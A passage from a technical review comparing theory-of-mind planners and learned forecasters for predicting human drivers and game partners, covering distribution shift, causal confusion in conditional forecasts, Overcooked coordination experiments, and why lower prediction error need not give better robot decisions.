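- **New exits.** The models learned from 1,948 examples of vehicles leaving a roundabout by one lane, then predicted vehicles taking every available path.
- **New maps.** They learned from 39,764 examples covering all the exits on that map, then predicted traffic on other maps.
- **Added noise.** They learned from all the maps, then received observed positions with random errors added.

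The table gives the average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths.

| Condition | LSTM, familiar | Planner, familiar | LSTM, shifted | Planner, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.527 | 0.721 | 2.965 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.367 | 0.822 | 1.691 | 1.063 |
| Added noise | 0.356 | 0.819 | 7.086 | 1.043 |

On familiar data, the LSTM's error was 27 to 57 per cent lower than the planner's. When conditions shifted, the LSTM's error grew to between 4.6 and 20 times its level on familiar data, while the planner's grew by 11 to 29 per cent.

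Which model predicts better overall depends on how often a robot meets unfamiliar conditions. The planner has the lower average error once the share of encounters resembling the shifted data exceeds about 8 per cent for new exits, 42 per cent for new maps and 7 per cent for noise. Average error understates the planner's advantage, because a few predictions that are wrong by many metres can matter more for safety than many that are wrong by 30 centimetres.

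### How each model failed

On familiar data, many of the LSTM's worst errors involved vehicles that had stopped, or nearly stopped, at stop signs or in congestion. These cases were rare in the recordings, and the LSTM predicted that the vehicles would keep moving. The planner handled these cases well because its objective included stopping at signs and avoiding collisions.

When vehicles took new exits, the LSTM sometimes predicted a drastic turn towards the exit in its training data, or a path straight through obstacles. On new maps, it sometimes predicted that vehicles would leave the road.

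The planner's failures came from its structure. Sun and colleagues gave both models a *reference path*, the vehicle's route through the junction, and the planner treated it as a hard constraint. When the data contained the wrong path, the planner still followed it, as it would follow an incorrect map on a real road. It also produced some unnatural movements, either because its features left out something drivers care about or because the optimiser found a poor solution. With noisy inputs, it misjudged vehicles' speed and direction.

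The new-exits result is less impressive than it looks because of the reference path. The test changed which exits drivers took, and the planner's reference path already showed each driver's exit. The LSTM received the path too, but it was trained on vehicles that all left by one lane, so using the path would have done little to improve its predictions in training. Much of the planner's stability in this test may therefore come from having the correct route rather than from correct assumptions about what drivers want. The new-maps test is more convincing because the LSTM was trained on several exits and its error still more than quadrupled.

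The errors added in the noise test had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If these figures are in metres and the errors are independent at each step, extending a straight line through the last two noisy positions would put the forecast off by roughly 3 metres on average from the noise alone. The LSTM was off by 7 metres, much more than the lost information made unavoidable. The experiment didn't test the obvious remedy of training it on noisy histories. Sun and colleagues accept that data augmentation and better architectures would help such networks, but doubt that they would eliminate the problem of unfamiliar and rare situations.

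### Detecting when to switch

If the LSTM is better in ordinary conditions and the planner in unusual ones, a robot could use the LSTM by default and switch to the planner when it detects unusual conditions. Sun and colleagues tested four detectors for deciding when to switch, none of which had access to the shifted data in advance.

The first was an *ensemble* of five LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The robot switched when the LSTMs' predicted end points were too spread out. The second used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network produces imitations of the training data and another learns to tell them from the real data. The robot switched when this second network classified a vehicle's history as unlike the training data.

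The third was a classifier that took as input the LSTM's prediction and the situation. Its training labels came from the LSTM's predictions on familiar data, where a prediction counted as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The fourth used the driver's observed movement and switched if the LSTM had given that movement a low probability. Sun and colleagues tried this online detector with 5 and 30 steps of observation.

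The next table shows the error in metres on the shifted data.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | 2.965 | 1.691 | 7.086 |
| Planner alone | 0.80 | 1.063 | 1.043 |
| Ensemble | 1.270 | 0.937 | 2.269 |
| GAN | 0.912 | not reported | 1.465 |
| Classifier | 0.680 | 0.742 | 1.059 |
| Online, 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.846 | 1.521 |
| Online, 30 steps | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.902 |

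On familiar data, every hybrid's error was either lower than the LSTM's or at most 4 centimetres higher. On shifted data, every hybrid did much better than the LSTM alone. The planner alone is the harder baseline there, and the hybrids using the ensemble, the GAN and the 5-step detector all did worse than it for both new exits and noise.

The ensemble failed because its members often agreed on the same wrong prediction. They had the same architecture and data, and Sun and colleagues suggest that gradient descent led them to similar solutions even though many different functions would have fitted the recordings. In the earlier merging example, five networks that all learn the flat curve will make the same wrong prediction about a complete merge. Disagreement between members shows that the data are consistent with more than one prediction, but members can agree even when that is the case.

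The GAN received only the vehicles' histories, not the road layout, and many histories from the shifted data looked ordinary. For example, a vehicle approaching a roundabout may move in much the same way whichever exit it takes.

The classifier did well in unfamiliar conditions despite learning only from familiar ones. The LSTM had made enough bad predictions on the familiar data for the classifier to learn their typical signs, such as a path that leaves the road or doesn't stop at a stop sign. The same signs help identify bad predictions on a new map. Sun and colleagues note that the classifier could miss wrong predictions that look plausible. For a merging robot, the most serious error may well be of this kind, since it is normal for the other driver either to brake or to hold speed.

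The 30-step online detector identified the LSTM's failures with 100 per cent accuracy, but only because it had observed the driver for the whole period that the LSTM was predicting, by which time the prediction is useless. Its scores are best read as a rough limit on what switching between these two models could achieve. The classifier came within about 0.16 metres of those scores in all three tests. The 5-step detector was more practical but much less accurate, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as a fallback alongside a faster method.

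They also acknowledge that both predictors were basic, and that the study measured prediction error without having a robot plan with either model. Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better robot behaviour, as the merging task with the aggressive driver showed.

### Have newer forecasters closed the gap?

The LSTM is now a weak baseline. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) trained three much stronger forecasters on three driving datasets and tested each on all of them. Each forecaster predicts six possible paths for a vehicle. The score is the distance in metres between the vehicle's actual position after six seconds and the closest of the six predicted end points, plus a penalty of at most 1 for giving that path a low probability. The results below are for MTR, the largest of the three, with 60 million parameters.

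| Training data | Trajectories | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

MTR trained on nuScenes had about three and a half times the error of a Waymo-trained MTR when both were tested on Waymo. But the Waymo-trained version did only 8 per cent worse on nuScenes than the version trained there, so a large dataset from elsewhere can nearly make up for a lack of local data. Size isn't the only reason, because the Waymo examples still transferred best when Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller forecaster and 30,000 examples from each dataset. They attribute this to the greater variety of manoeuvres in Waymo.

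Training on all three datasets together gave the best or equal-best score in every column, but this doesn't test transfer, because the pool includes training data from each test dataset. On nuScenes, pooling reduced the error from 4.52 to 2.97 for vehicles whose final position a simple extrapolation missed by 30 to 50 metres, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 for those it missed by 50 to 100 metres, despite about sixty times as much data.

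Some of the loss between datasets comes from differences in sensors and labelling, so Feng and colleagues also compared cities within one dataset. Their smaller forecaster, trained in Pittsburgh, scored 2.4 there, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore. Trained in Singapore, where people drive on the left, it scored 2.1 there and 4.9 in Pittsburgh.

Built-in assumptions can still help a modern network. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, built a small forecaster whose inputs and outputs must be smooth polynomial curves. They trained it on Argoverse 2 alongside two leading forecasters, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, and tested all three on Waymo with forecasts of 4.1 seconds. From Argoverse 2 to Waymo, the average error of each model's top prediction went from 0.90 to 1.32 metres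 for QCNet, from 0.99 to 1.74 for Forecast-MAE, and from 1.16 to 1.14 for the polynomial model. The polynomial model, which has under a twentieth of QCNet's parameters, was therefore the least accurate of the three on familiar data but the most accurate on unfamiliar data. QCNet was still slightly more accurate on Waymo when scored on the best of six predictions.

The stability disappeared when *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) reversed the test, training the same models on Waymo and testing them on Argoverse 2, which is less than half the size. The polynomial model still transferred best, but the error of its top prediction rose by 78 per cent. The paper suggests that its version of the Waymo task may have been easier, or that the Waymo recordings may contain less noise, but it confirms neither explanation. The polynomial model's built-in assumption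 is also about smooth curves rather than goals, so these results support built-in structure in general more than theory of mind in particular.

More recent results are just as mixed. *CAMNet* (2025) tested forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 on a new dataset built from messages that vehicles broadcast to each other. They did worse than a formula that assumes constant speed and direction, but the CAMNet forecaster beat the formula after further training on the new data. *LongComp* (2025) found that MTR performed significantly worse on unfamiliar combinations of driving conditions. Modelling a vehicle's own motion and its social surroundings separately reduced the average gap to between 2.8 and 11.5 per cent. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that MTR and another standard forecaster, Wayformer, performed promisingly on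 unseen datasets, though its own model, which builds in vehicle physics, did better. In *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024), a structured network performed only about 8 to 10 per cent worse when it moved from intersections to roundabouts.

*Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey so far, covering 24 datasets and 552 pairings of training and test data. The researchers found that how well a model transfers depends strongly on how similar its training and test datasets are. They measured similarity by training one network to represent scenes from every dataset and comparing the distributions of those representations. This measure could help an engineer choose training data for a new city, provided that recordings from the city already exist.

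Modern forecasters have therefore narrowed the gap where their training data is large and varied, but they have not closed it. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues included a planner with inferred goals, so it is an open question whether one would still beat these forecasters in unfamiliar conditions. Sun and colleagues' planner was about as basic as their LSTM, so its results aren't a reliable guide either.

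### Mistaking correlation for influence

All these tests score predictions of where a vehicle will go. A robot choosing a plan needs to answer the question posed in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021): "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The natural approach is to give a forecaster one recorded car's future path as an extra input and train it to predict the paths of the other cars. The robot then substitutes its own plan for the recorded path. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) explain in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* why this can be dangerous.

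Suppose that half the drivers approaching a junction slow down for reasons of their own, just after the forecast begins. A second car, waiting to pull out, does so 90 per cent of the time if the driver slows and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. In the recordings where it pulls out, the proportion of drivers who slowed is

$$P(\text{slows} \mid \text{pulls out}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

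A forecaster that learns this will be accurate on new recordings. But a robot that pulls out regardless of what the driver does will find that only half the drivers slow:

$$P\big(\text{slows} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{pulls out})\big) = 0.5.$$

The "do" means that someone imposes the action from outside rather than observing it. In this example, the second car has no influence on the driver. The correlation exists because the driver influences the second car, but the forecaster treats it as influence in the other direction.

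Tang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human drives at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, and whichever car would arrive sooner at its current speed has priority. The robot then accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, up to 10 metres per second. According to the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When they simulated the robot carrying out this plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise braked much later than forecast.

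This is because the human can react only to what the robot has done so far. If the human keeps driving at 8 metres per second, the robot gains priority after 0.75 seconds, when the human has 9 metres left. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 3.6 metres per second squared. A driver who knew the plan from the beginning would need 2.1, and the conditional forecast in effect describes that driver.

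The same flaw appeared in Trajectron++, a forecaster that can take a robot's plan as input. Tang and colleagues divided the recorded plan into three two-second segments and measured how much each improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The two later segments each contributed about a third as much as the first, though they should have contributed nothing, since nobody can react to a movement that hasn't happened. When the researchers blocked the connection that carried the whole plan into the start of the forecast, the later segments' contribution fell to almost zero.

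The flawed version would have done better on the standard tests. On a measure of how much probability a forecast gives to the true path, it scored 13 per cent better than a forecaster without the plan, while the corrected version scored only 5 per cent better. In recordings, a car's later movements contain information about what the other driver did earlier, so a forecaster that uses this information will be more accurate. Tang and colleagues argue that judging models only by their accuracy on recordings will always favour the wrong one for planning.

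Blocking the connection removes only one source of false influence. A driver might wave another car across, and position data won't include the wave. A forecaster that respects the order of events can still learn that drivers wait when another car pulls out, without learning that they had waved it across. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues more generally that identifying how others would respond to an action nobody took requires explicit causal assumptions, not just the action as an input.

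A theory-of-mind model makes such assumptions, but they may be wrong. Sadigh and colleagues' planner also assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan in advance. Its estimates of what drivers value can also be wrong, because the Boltzmann likelihood treats the other car's entire path as given. If drivers slowed for their own reasons and other cars took advantage of this, inverse reinforcement learning may attribute the slowing to a strong dislike of collisions and overestimate the weight drivers place on avoiding them.

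On-policy data, collected while the robot chooses its own actions, covers the right situations and also includes everything that went into each choice. A model that accounts for all of these inputs at each step can separate the driver's reaction to the robot from the robot's reaction to the driver. Recordings of other people lack some of the information each driver was reacting to.

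## Evidence from a cooperative cooking game played by people

Unlike a recording of traffic, a recording of a simple video game contains everything the players could see. Games also let researchers test a human model in use by pairing people with a computer-controlled player, or *agent*, and counting the points each pair earns. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the commercial game *Overcooked* for this purpose in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), and many later studies have used it.

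Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup they serve earns the pair 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks are constantly in each other's way, and in Coordination Ring they have to agree on which direction to walk around the kitchen. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook is better placed for different jobs, and in Counter Circuit the cooks do better by passing onions across a counter than by carrying them around it.

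When two players meet in the ring, one has to give way, as when two cars meet on a narrow street, and each player's best move depends on how the other will respond. Overcooked can therefore show whether a model fitted to real people helps an agent interact with them, which the tests with simulated and recorded drivers could not.

The results don't carry over directly to driving, though. The game's rules specify the reward, so it can be built into a theory-of-mind model, which would have to infer it on a road. Both players share one score, whereas drivers have their own destinations. Cooks who bump into each other lose only a moment, so nothing in the game resembles a crash. A car also keeps moving when its driver does nothing, unlike a cook in the game.

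### Why assuming a perfect partner is risky

In *self-play*, an agent learns by trial and error while playing with copies of itself. The method needs no human data and has produced agents that compete with human experts at Go and StarCraft. But it prepares the agent for a partner who is as good at scoring as the agent and has the same habits. In effect, this is a theory-of-mind model that assumes the partner makes no errors.

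In a competitive game, it is fairly safe to assume that the other player will play perfectly. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent that assumes this chooses the option that guarantees 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses the option worth 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner blunders.

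Agents that train together can also settle on conventions that nobody else would guess. In the card game Hanabi, where players give hints about each other's cards, agents learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

### Training with a cloned human

Carroll and colleagues recruited people online and recorded them playing in pairs. After discarding incomplete games and very poor ones, they had between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, or roughly 45 minutes of play. They split the games into two halves and trained a small network on each by behaviour cloning. One network served as the human model, and the other, the *human proxy*, stood in for a person during tests. Because the data was limited, the networks received 64 hand-designed features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of the raw state of the game.

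The main agent then learned by PPO with the first clone as its partner. This combines two of the approaches, since the agent's policy is model-free but its training partner is a black-box human model. In four of the five kitchens, the agent started with self-play and moved gradually to playing with the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work. Training with a person instead of the clone would have been impractical, since that transition alone lasted between 2.5 and 6 million steps, or roughly 100 to 250 hours of play at the game's speed.

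For comparison, the researchers trained one agent purely by self-play and another in a population of three agents that learned by playing with one another. Both scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the human proxy, where they struggled to match the first clone used directly as an agent. With the proxy, the agent trained with the clone scored higher than either and came closer to the score of an ideal agent trained with the proxy itself.

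This test is easy for the clone because the proxy was trained by the same method on data from the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues therefore also recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the clone earned the most in three kitchens. In the other two kitchens, it earned about as much as the better of the other agents. Overall, its advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant.

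Those figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early, but in many the person mainly got in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would react. When the researchers included all the games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). People will test robot cars too, so the result from all the games is arguably more relevant to driving.

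The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was in the way, and people learned to move. The clone doesn't learn during a game, so an agent trained with it can't find out that people do, which is a substantial limitation for a robot that plans around its influence on people.

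The clone may instead have succeeded because it behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to more situations during training. This could help whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population should also have added variety but did not solve the problem. However, their population had only three agents with the same architecture and reward, which doesn't provide much variety, and later studies with larger populations did considerably better.

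### Planning with an imperfect clone

The same study tested planning agents in the two kitchens where the computation was feasible. One planner ignored the human data. It worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, observed what its partner did, and planned again. Paired with the human proxy, it scored far below what was achievable, largely because it assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible. A planner that knew exactly how the proxy would act did much better. But a planner that used the first clone to predict the proxy could do much worse than the one that ignored human data, and often scored little or nothing.

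The cause was a kind of loop. To keep the search manageable, the researchers made the planner and both clones deterministic, so the same state always led to the same actions. Suppose the planner waits for its partner to step out of a doorway, as its model predicts, but the partner stays put. The state hasn't changed, so the planner makes the same prediction and waits again, until the game ends. The merging robot got stuck in a similar way, but its data never contradicted its network, whereas this planner's predictions failed repeatedly and it had no way to learn from that.

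A person would probably move sooner or later, and a little randomness on either side would break the loop, so the experiment is a poor guide to how badly such a planner would do with people. It does show that the same human data can be good enough for training an agent but too inaccurate for planning, since the agent that learned by trial and error with the clone did well with the same proxy.

### People who deviate in the same way every time

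Laidlaw and Dragan used the recordings from this study to test Boltzmann rationality on people whose reward was known. In all three kitchens they tried, it predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing.

Much of the difficulty came from people standing still, which they did more than half the time, probably because the game runs too fast for people to do something useful at every step. Standing still wastes time, so a model in which people nearly maximise their score gives it a low probability. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded those steps, Boltzmann rationality predicted better, though still not as well as a clone. The result therefore partly reflects reaction times, which makes it weaker evidence than it first appears that people don't pursue the score.

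Their alternative keeps the assumption that people pursue a reward, but changes what they are choosing between. Boltzmann rationality assigns a probability to each trajectory. The *Boltzmann policy distribution* assigns one to each policy, meaning a complete way of playing that specifies how likely the person is to take each action in every state:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that someone following policy $\pi$ can expect. Because a person keeps the same policy throughout, each action is evidence about later ones. After observing a player for a while, the model updates the probability of each policy by Bayes' rule and averages their predictions:

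$$p(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(\pi \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, d\pi.$$

In the earlier example, a person walks to work by the longer route four days in a row. For simplicity, we assume that only three policies are possible. With $\beta = 1$ and the invented rewards below, the probabilities change as follows.

| Policy | Total reward, relative to the best | Probability before day 1 | Probability after four days on the longer route |
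|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the shorter route | 0 | 67% | 0% |
| Toss a coin each day | −1 | 24% | 15% |
| Always take the longer route | −2 | 9% | 85% |

The predicted chance of the longer route is 21 per cent on the first day (9 per cent plus half of 24) and 93 per cent on the fifth.

A cooking game has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes in the state of the game and a string of 1,000 random numbers, with each string producing a different policy. The training favoured policies that score well and vary from one another. They then sampled 50,000 policies, had each one play a game, and trained a second network to predict the next action from the game so far. This is close to teaching a network about goals by pre-training it on simulated people who have them, the experiment that the driving comparison lacked.

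The second network trained on no human play, but by adapting to each player over a single game of under three minutes, it predicted people's actions nearly as well as a clone trained on many recorded games. The clone was slightly more likely to predict the right action when the player did something other than stand still. To check that the reward was contributing to the predictions, Laidlaw and Dragan repeated the procedure with random policies that ignored the score. The resulting predictions looked almost as good overall, but they were poor when the researchers excluded standing still.

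The method was given the reward, which was a considerable advantage. A robot on the road would first have to estimate what drivers care about, and its errors would carry over into every policy it considered. The tests of collaboration also used a cloned proxy instead of people. In all three kitchens, agents trained with partners from the new distribution did better with this proxy than agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners. They did nearly as well as an agent trained with a clone, except in Forced Coordination, where they fell short. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the distribution's advantage in prediction comes from using those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train.

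### Starting from a competent player

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, build the assumption that people pursue goals into a network's starting weights. They train the network by self-play until it plays very well, then train it on human play by behaviour cloning. Because the network has already learned how to make soup, it only has to learn from the human data how people differ from a good player. Unlike a reward with a few weights, this starting point doesn't limit what the network can represent once it has more data.

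A harder test replaced the separate clones for each kitchen with a single network that had to work in any of about 10 trillion possible kitchens. The network had no hand-designed features, and its training data came from one game in each of 40 kitchens. In five test kitchens, an ordinary clone paired with a copy of itself never delivered a soup. The clone that began as a good player scored much closer to the "human" it was imitating.

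The two clones were about equally good, however, by the standard measure of prediction error. The average loss on the test kitchens was 1.60 for the ordinary clone and 1.70 for the clone that began as a good player, or 1.61 when Yang and colleagues retrained only its last layer. The ordinary clone got its low loss mainly by predicting that the player would stand still, which is right about half the time but makes no soup if a clone acts on it.

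The paper describes the method as vastly more data-efficient, but it tests only one amount of data in each setting, so it does not measure how much human play the method saves. The method also uses a lot of computation in place of human data. Its self-play stage took about 600 million steps, which would take nearly three years at the game's speed.

Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in nearly all the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. The agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than one trained only by self-play, so, as with the planner, using a poor human model was worse than assuming that people play perfectly.

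The main weakness of this evidence is that the "human" was a program in both the training data and the tests. It stood still half the time and otherwise took the next step of an efficient plan, which suits a method that starts from efficient play. Yang and colleagues report similar preliminary results with two other programs that sometimes chose the wrong job or move, but they did not test the method with people.

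Real people may be further from efficient play. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, using a different game in which two players move towards goals on an eight-by-eight grid. They told 190 people which goal to reach and recorded 30 games from each. Assuming that people take the shortest path gave correct predictions for 45 per cent of moves in the test data. A network trained on about 136,000 moves by other players predicted 79 per cent correctly.

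The 45 per cent figure may understate how efficient people were. If a goal is two squares up and two across, a player can start in either direction without wasting a step, so a model that predicts only one move will often be wrong even when the player is perfectly efficient. The comparison also leaves out Boltzmann rationality and other models that allow for mistakes, so it is evidence against strict optimality but not against theory of mind in general.

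The same researchers then had 400 people each play with one of five agents. This time the players chose their own goals, and a pair scored only if both reached goals of the same type. An agent trained with the learned model of people's moves beat a self-play agent, but was not significantly better than an agent trained with a varied population and no human data. The best agent used a model in which the person watches the agent's moves, infers where it is heading and responds. The agent could therefore influence the person's choice of goal through its early moves. The learned model of people's moves didn't capture this influence because its training data came from people who already knew their goal.

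### Partners invented without human data

The varied population in that experiment came from *fictitious co-play*, a method Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each. A final agent then trains with all of them, so it has to cope with partners of different habits and abilities.

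All these partners are still trying to earn the game's own reward, even if some do it badly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how training with such partners can fail in a kitchen where onions are close by and tomatoes are far away. Onion soup is quicker to make, so every partner in the collection learned to make only onion soup. When the final agent met a partner who preferred tomatoes, it added onions to the tomato soup and spoiled it.

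Yu and colleagues address this by giving some training partners a hidden reward. Each hidden reward is a randomly weighted sum of events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. The final agent trains with 36 partners, half with hidden rewards and half from a varied population that pursues the ordinary score. In this comparison, the hidden-reward partners count as theory-of-mind models whose weights the designer samples instead of estimating from data. Yu and colleagues also prove that any fixed way of playing is a best response under some hidden reward, so the useful information is in the designer's list of events.

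The benefit depends heavily on the partner, as these average scores show.

| Partner | Fictitious co-play | More varied population | Hidden rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human, Counter Circuit | 94 | 110 | 107 |
| Program that only adds tomatoes, distant-tomato kitchen | 16 | 20 | 278 |
| Real people, kitchen with several recipes | 317 | 321 | 383 |

The hidden rewards made no clear difference with a cloned human, helped moderately with real people, and helped a great deal with a program that had a strong preference. The last row reflects only about a dozen players, because it comes from one of five groups of volunteers, 60 people in all. In the two simplest kitchens, all the methods scored about the same with people. The study with volunteers didn't include an agent trained with a cloned human, so it can't show whether assumed preferences are better than human data.

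Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly compared training on human data with training on simulated partners in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, but didn't include the hidden-reward method. They had 80 people play with nine agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder version with tomatoes as well as onions. In the harder kitchen, the agent trained with a clone did better than all three existing methods that used only simulated partners, whereas earlier published results had favoured fictitious co-play over training with a clone.

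For agents that used human data, Liang and colleagues measured scores only with real people. An agent trained with a clone can learn to exploit quirks that the clone shares with a cloned proxy, and then score well with the proxy for reasons that don't apply to people. The agent trained with a clone may have had this advantage in Laidlaw and Dragan's collaboration results.

Their own method trains a network to summarise each partner's style as a short list of numbers and to reproduce the partner's behaviour from that list. Giving the network new lists produces new simulated partners, including ones whose style lies between those in the data. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained with these partners scored 88 with people, while an agent trained directly with the simulated population the network had learned from scored 64. When trained on human data alone, the method improved on the ordinary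 clone in only one of the two kitchens. The 20 to 50 recorded human games gave the network too few examples to learn from.

To build the best agent, the researchers trained the network on simulated partners, adjusted it with the human games, and then drew new partners mostly from styles close to those of the recorded people. This agent scored 60 per cent more with people than the strongest existing method in Counter Circuit and 43 per cent more in the harder kitchen. The human games worked better for choosing among simulated partners than as the only source of partners. But the simulated partners have to include the behaviour that people will show. In one of the populations, no partner cooked with tomatoes, so the new partners the network generated from it never used them either, and the resulting agent did poorly with people in the harder kitchen.

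## Whether more accurate prediction gives better robot behaviour

In the cooking experiments, a clone that never delivered a soup had a slightly lower prediction error than one that cooked well. In the merging task, a robot earned more reward when it wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down. Tests in which a robot acts on forecasts of human movement give only limited support to the assumption that a smaller forecasting error leads to better robot behaviour. Researchers still rely on this assumption when they judge most forecasters by their average displacement error on recordings.

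### Which errors matter

Suppose a robot car waiting at a side road needs 4 seconds to cross a lane. It crosses if it predicts that the next car is more than 4 seconds away. The table gives invented predictions from two models for three approaching cars.

| Approaching car | Actual arrival | Model A | Decision with A | Model B | Decision with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | Wait | 1.5 s | Wait |
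| Borderline | 3.8 s | 4.1 s | Cross | 3.0 s | Wait |
| Distant | 9.0 s | 9.1 s | Cross | 7.0 s | Cross |

Model A's predictions are off by 0.2 seconds on average, and model B's by 1.1 seconds. But A's prediction for the borderline car falls on the wrong side of the 4-second threshold, so the robot pulls out when it should wait. Although B is less accurate for every car, the robot makes the right decision every time when it uses B.

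B's errors are harmless partly because they are all on the cautious side. If B had predicted 4.6 seconds for the borderline car, an error of the same size in the other direction, the robot would have pulled out, yet B's average error would be the same. The planner also matters, because a robot that crosses only when the predicted arrival is more than 4.5 seconds away makes the right decision with either model.

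A planner tends to pick plans that its model overvalues, so one rare error can do more harm than many ordinary ones. Suppose the best of 100 plans is worth 5, and one plan leads to a crash and is worth −20. One model values the other 99 plans correctly but gives the crash plan a value of 6, so the robot picks that plan and crashes, even though the model's average error is only 0.26. Another model undervalues every plan by 1. Its average error is nearly four times as large, but the ranking of the plans doesn't change, so the robot picks the best one. A test on recorded driving could easily miss the first model's error, since people rarely drive the way the crash plan requires.

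Forecasts also take time to compute. One of the slower predictors described below takes 0.224 seconds per forecast, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 3.4 metres. If each candidate plan needs its own forecast, a slow predictor also limits how many plans the planner can compare.

### Objective mismatch and value equivalence

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named the general problem. *Objective mismatch* occurs when engineers train a model to assign high probability to recorded events, then use it to choose actions that maximise a reward not used in training. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

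The mismatch arises because models have limited capacity. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a small model that predicts camera images. It may reproduce the background well but neglect small moving objects, because the background makes up more of the error. Similarly, a traffic forecaster may do well on the many vehicles driving steadily and badly on the few about to do something that matters for the robot's plan. Both theory-of-mind and black-box models can have this problem, since inverse reinforcement learning and ordinary network training both fit what people did without accounting for the robot's reward.

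One response is to judge a model by the calculations the planner will make with it. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models *value equivalent* if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. A Bellman update estimates how good a state is from the immediate reward and the value of the state that follows:

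$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(x,u) + \gamma\, v(x')\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $u$ is the action it chooses in state $x$, $x'$ is the next state, $v$ gives each state a value, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. A model whose updates match those of the real world is good enough for those policies and functions, even if it gets other things wrong. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that such a model can ignore parts of the world that don't affect the task.

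For example, suppose a driver is equally likely to leave a gap of 10 or 20 metres, and a model always predicts 15. If the value of a gap is proportional to its length, the model gives the right average value, so it is value equivalent to the truth. But if gaps under 12 metres are worth 0 and longer ones are worth 1, the true average is 0.5 and the model gives 1, a dangerous overestimate. A human model fitted to one objective may therefore need retraining when the designer changes the objective.

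### Predictors in simulated traffic

An *open-loop* test scores predictions against recordings, while in a *closed-loop* test the robot acts on the predictions and the outcome is scored. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on eight predictors, ranging from a rule that every vehicle keeps its current velocity to large neural networks. They left two other networks out of the closed-loop tests because those networks ran too slowly.

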